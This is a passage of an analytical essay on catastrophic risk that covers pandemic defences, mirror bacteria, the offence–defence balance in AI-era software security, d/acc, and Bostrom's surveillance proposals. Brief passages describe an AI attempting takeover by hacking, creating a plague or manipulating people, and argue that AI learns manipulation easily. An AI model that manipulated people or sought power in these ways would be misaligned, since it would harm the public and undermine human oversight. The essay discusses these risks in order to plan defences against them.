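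Even a 1.5% annual risk of an epidemic that causes 100,000 deaths is far from a forecast of extinction, since Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is about 12,000 times that death toll. The study provides good evidence that ordinary safeguards can make epidemics less likely, but much weaker evidence that they would stop the most capable attackers.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with unusual symptoms. Esvelt proposes instead to sequence all the genetic material in samples from places such as sewers and airports, then look for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. This could reveal a pathogen before anyone knew what to test for. Sequencing doesn't prevent infections by itself, but it gives people time to use the other defences.

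If infections double every three days, a detection system that can spot a pathogen at a tenth of the previous level gives about ten days' more warning. It also needs roughly ten times as much sequencing, so the cost rises steeply as warning time increases.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Wegrzyn and colleagues (2022) tested volunteers arriving at four American airports and detected one Omicron subvariant 43 days before the next report of it in North America. But they were testing for a known virus. Finding an unknown pathogen in sewage is harder, because its genetic material may make up a tiny fraction of the sample. SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, has run pilots of this kind of monitoring, but they are still far from a worldwide warning system.

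### Masks and clean air

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2025 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that mostly simple technology could protect people even from the worst pathogens. A microbe cannot get through a good physical barrier, and heat, ultraviolet light or common chemicals will kill it, however someone has altered its genes. Defenders can therefore protect themselves from a new pathogen before they understand it.

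His plan has four parts: protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, early detection, and medical treatments developed while the first three keep people alive. He favours reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters, which can last twenty years in storage and go six months without a new filter. The masks cost about $10 each, so supplying 50 million essential workers would cost about $500 million, less than many countries spend on a single warship.

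American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted mask of this type cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth, and that a full-face version cuts them to a fiftieth. In practice people wear masks badly, take them off to eat, and rarely wear them at home, so buildings need protection too. High-grade filters remove 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to catch, but only from air that passes through them. For homes, Snyder-Beattie suggests propylene glycol, a cheap chemical used in stage fog. Experiments in the 1940s showed that its vapour can kill airborne germs, and he believes industry already makes enough of it for an emergency.

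Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at a wavelength that kills microbes but hardly penetrates human skin or eyes, so it can shine in occupied rooms. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that far-UVC lamps cut live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. The lamps are still expensive for ordinary homes, and they produce some ozone, which can harm people in badly ventilated rooms.

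Killing microbes in a room doesn't always prevent much disease. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put an older type of germicidal ultraviolet lamp in the shared areas of Australian care homes and found at most a modest fall in respiratory infections. Residents could still infect each other elsewhere. The result is a reason not to rely on partial installation, though people facing a deadly pandemic would presumably be more thorough.

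These defences exist, but few places are ready to use them on the necessary scale. IFP expects that if an attack came soon, people would stay at home and wait for vaccines, much as they did in 2020.

### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines can end an outbreak without people having to wear masks all the time. Britain authorized the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the vaccine prevented 95% of symptomatic cases in its main trial. But low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP.

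Governments and health organizations now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, which in principle is enough to go from one person to everyone on Earth. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid each other, but a vaccine that met the target could still come too late unless other measures had already slowed the spread.

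AI could shorten the time it takes to design vaccines and treatments, and Chan and colleagues report that it already helped with those for Covid-19. But the first Covid-19 vaccines took only days to design, and most of the remaining time went into testing, manufacturing and distribution. A superintelligence might speed these up too, and so might factories that governments build in advance.

### How layers multiply

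Screening and AI safeguards make an attack less likely, whereas masks, clean air and vaccines reduce its spread. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, these measures must cut transmission by more than 75% for the outbreak to shrink. Two independent measures that each halve transmission are not quite enough, because each case still causes one more (4 × ½ × ½ = 1). A third such measure lowers this to an average of one half. A thousand infected people then infect 500, who infect 250, and the outbreak dies out after about a thousand further cases.

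More contagious diseases need more layers or better ones:

| People each case infects | Necessary fall in transmission | 50% layers needed | 80% layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More than 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | More than 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | More than 87.5% | 4 | 2 |
| 16 (similar to measles) | More than 93.75% | 5 | 2 |

The layers' effects multiply like this only if the layers are independent. If each one fully protects half the population, and the same half uses all three, the other half has no protection. Each case then still infects two people, and the outbreak keeps growing.

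Layers of defence help most when each prevents infections that the others miss. If each infected person would infect 4 others, half of them at home, masks that block 90% of transmission everywhere else would reduce that number only to 2.2. Adding air cleaning that prevents 70% of household infections would reduce it to 0.8. Neither measure would stop the outbreak alone, but together they would, without either having to be close to perfect.

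### Mirror bacteria as a stress test

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria, one of Nielsen's candidate recipes for ruin, would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore. These properties could make the molecules useful as drugs, but they could also make a living mirror bacterium disastrous.

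To recognize an infection, immune cells cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells. The enzymes that do the cutting fit proteins of normal handedness and would have great difficulty cutting mirror-image ones. Many of the body's sensors also depend on molecular shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the blood while provoking only a weak immune response. The viruses that limit ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through soil and oceans and attack animals and plants as well as people.

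Kate Adamala was working towards a mirror cell when she and other scientists began to examine these dangers. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Adamala and others gave up the work. The group thought building such an organism would take at least another decade, which left time to prevent it.

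Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research on mirror organisms should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating them. Scientists still disagree about the earlier steps toward making them. For example, a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would help produce drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

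Restraint has a good chance of working for now, because the project would need skills and money that few people have. It would become much less reliable if the work became easy. Some of the other layers of defence would then work much better than others. Standard sequencing relies on natural enzymes that cannot read mirror DNA, so sewage monitoring would miss it unless engineers designed new tests. Conventional vaccines might fail for the same reason as natural immunity. Some antibiotics would probably still work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant.

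Masks, filters, heat and ultraviolet light would work as well against mirror bacteria as against ordinary bacteria, since none depends on the handedness of molecules. This is the best evidence for Snyder-Beattie's view that physical barriers are the most dependable defence. But masks are a temporary measure. If mirror bacteria became established in soil and damaged crops, survivors might have to live and grow food behind barriers indefinitely.

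### Sotos's argument that biology comes first

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the danger of engineered pandemics. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he argues that an intelligence does harm only through the tools it controls, such as weapons or laboratories, and that people already control those tools. He also argues that narrow software that is superhuman at biology but little else will make the tools easier to use. Such software must arrive no later than superintelligence, he reasons, because superintelligence is by definition superhuman at biology too.

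Suppose that N people are able to end civilization and that each has a yearly chance P of doing so. The median time until somebody does it is then about

ln 2 / (N·P)

With 3,000 capable biologists and a P of one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more dangerous than one of the biologists shortens this by only 28 days. Sotos also counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them were capable, the median would be 3.8 years.

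These numbers illustrate the argument more than they support it. Nobody has shown that a typical author of five such papers could end civilization, and P is a guess. If Sotos's 180,000 had posed that danger since the end of 2015, civilization would have had about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. The title's claim also requires N to be very large. Sotos equates a malevolent superintelligence that has a 5% yearly chance of ending civilization with 50,000 more biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13, so superintelligence would be important in that case.

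His point about timing is stronger. A superintelligence cannot protect anyone from a pandemic that happens before it exists, so even people who expect it to end the time of perils need other defences until then. It is uncertain how long that will be, especially since forecasters have underestimated progress in AI.

Sotos doubts that defenders can keep up. A microbe can spread before anyone has a treatment, repairing a body is harder than damaging it, and medicines, unlike weapons, have to be safe. Defenders must also prepare for every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one to succeed. If this is right, ordinary defences only delay a catastrophe, which would strengthen the case that nothing weaker than superintelligence can end the danger. But these are mainly problems for medicine. An air filter doesn't have to repair a body, and the same filter works against many airborne pathogens.

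### Attacks that could get through

None of the layers requires advanced AI. Companies can screen orders with ordinary software, sequencing machines and masks are already on the market, and scientists developed the Covid-19 vaccines without anything close to superintelligence. AI could make most of these defences cheaper or faster. The larger obstacles today are gaps in the law, empty stockpiles and unprotected buildings.

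Some attacks could still defeat every layer of defence. A government with its own laboratories would not need to buy DNA or ask a public chatbot for help. Most people put on masks only after an alarm, and an infection that stayed silent for years might not raise one. HIV spread for decades before doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and there is still no vaccine. Continuous air cleaning needs no alarm, but it does nothing against diseases that spread by other routes. Sotos mentions transmission through water and lasting reservoirs in the environment. A pathogen that spread silently by such a route could infect much of humanity before anyone began to defend against it, and if it also destroyed crops, it could starve people it had not infected.

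## The balance between attack and defence, with software as a test

Sotos worries that an attacker needs only one success, but attack may not always be easier than defence. The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. If new technology tends to shift the balance towards defenders, ordinary progress could end the time of perils. If it tends to help attackers more, people may need something much more drastic, such as a superintelligence that stops anyone from attacking.

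Software offers a rough test. In 2026 attackers and defenders both had AI that was very good at finding security flaws.

### When both sides spend more

Scholars often state the balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half a country's border. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

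Their other main example is software. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker has found but that the people who would want to fix it have not. If a program has N flaws, and attackers find A of them at random while defenders find D, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

For a program with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Share of flaws that defenders find | Zero-days if attackers make the same effort | Zero-days if attackers make twice the effort |
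|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 180 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different software flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, few are left for attackers, however hard they look. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions and possibly in attacks by swarms of drones, but probably not in missile defence. They leave attacks with pathogens for others to study.

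The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover everything. A program has a limited number of flaws, but nobody could prepare a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen. There are far fewer routes into the body than possible pathogens, which is another reason to favour masks and clean air. Better AI alone may not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

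In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than in the table. The model also leaves out new flaws. If programmers add 100 a year and defenders remove half of all flaws each year, the number left after each yearly clean-up levels off at about 100. If defenders remove 90%, it levels off at about 11. The danger therefore persists at a fixed level unless defenders keep improving or programmers make fewer mistakes.

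Finally, the model treats finding a flaw as the same thing as fixing it. In 2026 that was its least realistic assumption.

### Putting defence first

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2025 paper, argues that asking which side the balance favours is not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. Bostrom's differential technological development has the same aim, and it doesn't require permanently banning any technology. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, they may still be able to develop the protective technologies first.

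Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, and that the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 10%. If governments delay the weapon by three years and bring the defence forward by five, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 2%.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version of this idea "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), he adds to Bostrom's policy the condition that defences should not rely on giving more power to central authorities. He argues that where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them, and the protector may then stay in power for good.

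In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin attributed Switzerland's liberal government partly to the mountains that protected the country from invaders. He wants technology to make the rest of the world more like Switzerland. The example is weak evidence, since mountainous countries have had all kinds of governments, but the worry about protectors is serious and applies to a protective superintelligence as much as to a king.

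Buterin sorts defences into four kinds:

| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and the loss of supplies | Solar power for each village, local food production, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filters, sewage monitoring, vaccines that can be made locally |
| Cyber | Hacking | Encryption, software with mathematically proven properties |
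| Information | Scams and misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

He separates the last two because any reasonable person can tell who the attacker is when somebody hacks a computer, but people often disagree about what counts as misinformation. He therefore likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that doesn't rely on a central authority to decide what is true. Users write corrections to posts and vote on which ones everyone should see.

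It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Buterin mentions that Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The kind of weapons it used could make every island hard to invade. But he is wary of working on them, because a weapon that helps a country defend itself this year may be used for a different purpose in another war.

### Whether AI favours attackers

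In a reply to Buterin's original 2023 essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AI may inherently work against defence and decentralization. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the manipulation worked. Protecting people from manipulation is harder to learn, since it requires telling manipulation apart from honest persuasion. Dai also expects AI to favour very large organizations. Companies and governments become inefficient as they grow, partly because their members want different things, but copies of a single AI would not have this problem.

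Buterin discussed both worries in the 80,000 Hours interview. He suggests protecting people from manipulation with AI assistants that work for their users. Some cryptocurrency wallets already block known scam websites and warn people before they make an unusual payment, and he would like similar software to protect people in everything they do online. He admits that somebody needs a reason to build it, because the makers of other applications often profit from exploiting their users. Such assistants would probably prevent a lot of fraud, but they don't fully answer Dai, who thinks a protective AI would find subtle manipulation hard to recognize.

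Buterin mostly agrees about centralization. He describes how the Russian government lets protests happen, identifies the protesters with facial recognition and arrests them later. He favours exempting AI that runs on people's own computers from regulation, so that ordinary people can keep using it. He also accepts that a balance of power among many superintelligences could easily be unstable. If they all improve at the same percentage rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If the more capable ones improve faster, its lead grows, and a single breakthrough might let it take over everything.

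In his 2025 essay, Buterin says the most compelling objection he heard came from people who work on AI safety, who said that building defences would be a fine plan for the next fifty years, but superintelligence might be only six years away. To gain time, he first suggests making people legally liable for harm that AI causes, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their systems. If that isn't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

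He calls both of these stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. In the meantime, people would build up defences. An AI that tried to take over the world might hack computers, create a plague or manipulate people. Cyber, biological and information defences would each make one of these harder.

This could work well against an AI somewhat more capable than people. It is less convincing against a superintelligence, which might attack in ways nobody had thought of. Buterin doesn't expect to hold out against superintelligence forever either. He hopes that people will eventually merge with AI through devices that connect computers to the brain, so that superintelligence will be partly human. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that this would last, arguing that building an aeroplane around a bird wouldn't make the aeroplane faster. Buterin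 offers d/acc as a way to make the arrival of superintelligence safer, and doesn't claim that humanity could do without superintelligence.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt even very useful inventions. They think nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. Instead, they recommend resilience, or making society better at limiting harm and recovering from it.

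Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because, if people all relied on the same few systems, one failure could affect everyone. They also doubt that AI companies can prevent most misuse by making their models refuse requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore rather improve the filters and browsers that protect the recipient.

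Events in software partly support them. AI's abilities have grown fast. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But people have been much slower to fix the flaws that AI finds.

Resilience is a good strategy for harms that people can survive. Its measures, such as better filters and faster repairs, are useful however quickly AI develops. But people cannot recover from extinction, so only the preventive half of resilience helps against dangers that could cause it.

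### Attackers and defenders in 2026

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

Because the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady while the number of flaws doubled, attackers exploited about twice as many. Google's researchers, using a much narrower count, also found an increase. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that they identified 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*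 (Woollacott, 2026) puts the growth that Google found at almost 100%.

Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that AI discovers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had helped to find, only two of which were known to have been exploited. This may be because defenders found them first, or because many were not worth exploiting.

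Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to fast attacks on dangerous flaws, rather than to a large number of new zero-days. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version of a program, and AI can help them use this to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once defenders know about it, so the model leaves out such attacks. Patching delays are worst in systems such as power grids. As *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains, their operators often can't interrupt them to install a patch, or rely on old software from a company that no longer exists, so flaws may stay open for years or even decades.

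In October an emergency tested how quickly defenders could respond. Researchers using AI models from OpenAI and Google to check PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, found two critical flaws, and word of them leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the developers, who released emergency fixes on October 21. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

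The defenders did well in that case, though partly because some websites could shut people out for a while without serious harm. The autumn as a whole was less encouraging. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes outages and cyberattacks that had "crippled the United States and the wider world" only weeks before. He also reports that researchers found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, many of which had still not been fixed.

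### Finding is faster than fixing

The best public data on repairs come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organizations early access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes the results.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the project had found 37,966 suspected flaws by November 2. Anthropic's record listed 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers but still open, and only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes.

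These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks them against Anthropic's own summary, according to which maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. That is still only about 12%. The record also leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

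People are the main bottleneck. In October Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they get a lot of false alarms from AI. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and decided that 19 described no security flaw and the other six described minor ones.

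Organizations that control their own software can move much faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). These may be easier to fix than flaws in other people's programs, but the contrast suggests that money and staff matter a lot. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. High spending on both sides may favour defenders, but only if the defenders spend the money.

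AI could also write the fixes, though it was not yet reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit it, or changed how the program worked. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about ordinary flaws, and the developers of both models have since released stronger models.

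Slow repairs become more dangerous as AI improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would benefit if both sides found the same flaws, but this is true only if defenders fix them promptly. Otherwise, attackers will probably find the flaws that maintainers have yet to fix. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI is making such rediscovery more likely. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw.

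### Letting defenders go first

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it matters a lot who gets a new tool first. In the program with 1,000 flaws, there are 90 zero-days if each side can find 10% of the flaws. A new AI that can find half of them raises the number of zero-days to 250 if both sides get it at once, but lowers it to 50 if only defenders get it.

Attackers will eventually get a similar AI. If defenders have fixed nothing by then, the number of zero-days will jump to 250. If they have found and fixed 90% of the flaws, it will stay at 50. A head start therefore helps mainly through the repairs people finish before it ends, so the backlog in Anthropic's record is worrying.

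Early access also requires someone to choose who gets it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic, a private company, decided which organizations could protect themselves first. This may well have been better than giving the model to everyone, but it is the kind of central control that Buterin hopes to avoid. Anthropic has since widened access. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company reorganized the programme in October into three levels for different kinds of defenders. It now also offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them.

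### From software to survival

The lesson about repairs probably also applies to disease, since people could become a good deal safer just by using existing masks and air filters. Early access could also help, for example by letting vaccine researchers use a powerful biological AI before its developer releases it to the public.

Other features of software make defence unusually easy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin argued that defenders can change a program almost however they like once they know its weakness, but they cannot rewrite the human body. A vaccine works like a patch, but more slowly and less directly. Buterin can imagine software with no flaws, because developers could run an excellent flaw-finding AI on every program before releasing it. Nobody can test and correct people in the same way, and the closest equivalent is to change their surroundings, for example with air filters.

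Software defenders can also fail many times without civilization ending. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws a year, they succeed about 1,400 times. But if there were 100 different ways to cause human extinction, each with a 1.4% chance of getting past every defence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 76%. Even in the last row of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where defenders find 99% of the flaws, attackers have about ten left, and a single one could be enough to cause extinction.

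Software developers have also learned much of what they know about security from failure. They study each break-in and fix the weakness, so the next attacker has to find another. Against an extinction-level threat, people would have to learn from smaller disasters, simulations and near misses, and have the defence in place before the first serious attack.

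## Surveillance, treaties and limits on technology

People can still try to prevent attacks that no filter, vaccine or software patch can make harmless. Bostrom's general remedy for a vulnerable world is therefore much stronger policing and global governance.

### Four ways to stabilize the world

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a dangerous technology from causing devastation:

- restrict technological development
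- change people's motives, so that nobody wants to cause devastation
- stop attackers through extremely effective policing
- create global institutions that can make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict

Bostrom expects little from restricting technology in general. Nearly everyone in the world would have to stop inventing, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Narrow restrictions make more sense, but some of them depend on keeping a discovery secret, which scientists seem bad at. Their dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. He adds that the known cases may make scientists look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because a secret they kept successfully might never become public.

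Changing motives does little to prevent attacks by individuals. Even if the apocalyptic residual (the people who would cause mass destruction if they could) were much smaller, it would still include enough people to carry out an attack with many possible weapons. Changing motives could work better on states, since only a few are powerful enough to matter. A weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the governments that had it were as friendly as those of Finland and Sweden. But nobody knows how to create that kind of relationship between rival great powers.

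Bostrom therefore puts most weight on policing and global governance, which deal with different dangers:

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Essential | Necessary if some states won't police their own people |
| Type-2a: states have reason to strike first | Little help, and perhaps harmful | Essential |
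| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Often unnecessary, since courts can punish polluters afterwards | Essential if some states would rather leave the effort to others |
| Type-0: a new technology causes an accident | Little help | Little help, since even a well-coordinated world would have gone ahead |

Better policing at home could make wars between states worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

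Some dangers require both policing and global governance. Suppose that a single release of a certain germ could kill billions, and that each of 195 countries has a 99.9% chance of preventing every attack from its territory in a given year. The chance that at least one country fails is still about 18% a year. Bostrom concludes that a state that refused to watch its citizens closely, even if its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else, and that other states would have grounds to make it comply.

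### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which guards could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names unless an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian language deliberately, to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

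Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, though he doesn't estimate what the system would actually cost. His calculation is just about right today. Monitoring about 8.3 billion people at that price would cost roughly $1.2 trillion a year, and the world economy produces about $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates. In 2019, when he published the claim, the same price would have come to about 1.2% of GDP, unless he adjusted GDP for the lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But $140 is more than a tenth of yearly output per person in the poorest countries, so richer ones would have to pay for much of it.

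Bostrom also finds it plausible that a state could stabilize a "considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities by using existing technology to the fullest extent. He was writing in 2019, when AI was far weaker than it is today, so this is important evidence against the necessity claim. If he is right, superintelligence would not be needed to contain many of the weapons that individuals might build.

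He offers this as a judgement and doesn't say how large the chunk is. Much depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from activities people want to allow. Suppose the police have a 2% chance each day of noticing a plot. If the plotters need a year, the police have a 99.9% chance of catching them. If they need a week, the chance is 13%. This assumes that each day's chance is independent, but some plotters would be consistently good at hiding. Existing technology could probably deal with a weapon that takes a team months to build, but a weapon that anyone can assemble in an afternoon might still require something close to superhuman policing.

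### Errors and abuse

Would-be mass killers are so rare that even an accurate test would flag mostly innocent people. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting such an attack, and that a test catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. In a world of 8 billion people, the test would flag 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept that ratio after losing a few great cities. If the test were wrong about one innocent person in a hundred, it would flag 80 million of them.

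An alarm in the Panopticon usually leads to a conversation rather than imprisonment, so errors matter much less. Bostrom also suggests that governments could require tags only for people on a list of suspects, as an alternative to imprisoning them.

Deliberate abuse is harder to deal with. A ruler could use the same cameras to find opponents before they organize. Even in a democracy, an intolerant majority could use them against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives. People who know that everything is recorded may also stop saying anything controversial. If the system covered the whole world, nobody could escape it by emigrating.

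Bostrom doubts that governments could safely wait until a danger appears before building anything like this. A scientific paper might reveal an easy way to kill millions, leaving only hours or days to respond, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could start using at any time. He argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That may be so, but its builders could not choose all the governments that would later control it.

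How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends on the danger that surveillance would reduce. On Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything except unaligned AI is about 0.08% a year. Global surveillance that removed three-quarters of this risk would still increase total existential risk if it had more than a 0.06% chance per year, about one in 1,700, of leading to permanent tyranny. It is hard to be confident that the risk would be that low under any government. Germany went from a new democratic constitution to dictatorship in fourteen years. But if somebody discovered an easy way to make a germ that kills billions, the comparison would favour surveillance, because the alternative would probably be disaster within a few years. At today's level of danger, the case for watching particular laboratories and materials is much stronger than the case for watching everyone.

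### Drexler on monitoring without mass surveillance

Bostrom hopes that good design could make surveillance harder to abuse. The engineer Eric Drexler develops this idea in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). He argues that people don't have to choose between privacy and safety, because "structured transparency" would control what information leaves a monitoring system, who receives it and for what purpose. In his view, people assume they have to choose because they think of monitoring as giving officials everything that the sensors record.

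In his sketch of a domestic system, AI searches a secure store of data for signs of a bomb plot or a biological attack. It can follow any clue but report only specific kinds of threat. Human investigators get a limited number of questions, each tied to a case, so they can't use the system to browse everybody's lives. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a court order does. Some actions require several people to approve them with separate encryption keys. Banks already do something similar when they search anonymized transactions for signs of money laundering.

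Requiring more keyholders to approve a request lowers the risk of corrupt approval but raises the risk that a genuine emergency request fails. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a request in an emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that they are all corrupt is one in 100,000, but a genuine emergency request fails 23% of the time. If any three are enough, the chance of a corrupt majority is 0.9%, and a genuine emergency request fails 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If the same ruling party appoints all five, the extra keys give no protection against that party.

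Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complicated and would have to work consistently, and that people would need good reasons to trust them. A government could also change the rules later. Structured transparency makes quiet abuse by a few officials much harder, but it protects less against a government that openly takes control of the system.

Monitoring that reveals only selected facts may be especially useful between states, since rivals often want to prove one thing without revealing others. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and left the contents of missile silos visible to satellites so that each could check the other's compliance. AI could extend this approach. *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that sufficiently secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries.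 An AI inspector might examine a secret laboratory and report only whether it had found a banned weapon. Both sides would still have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

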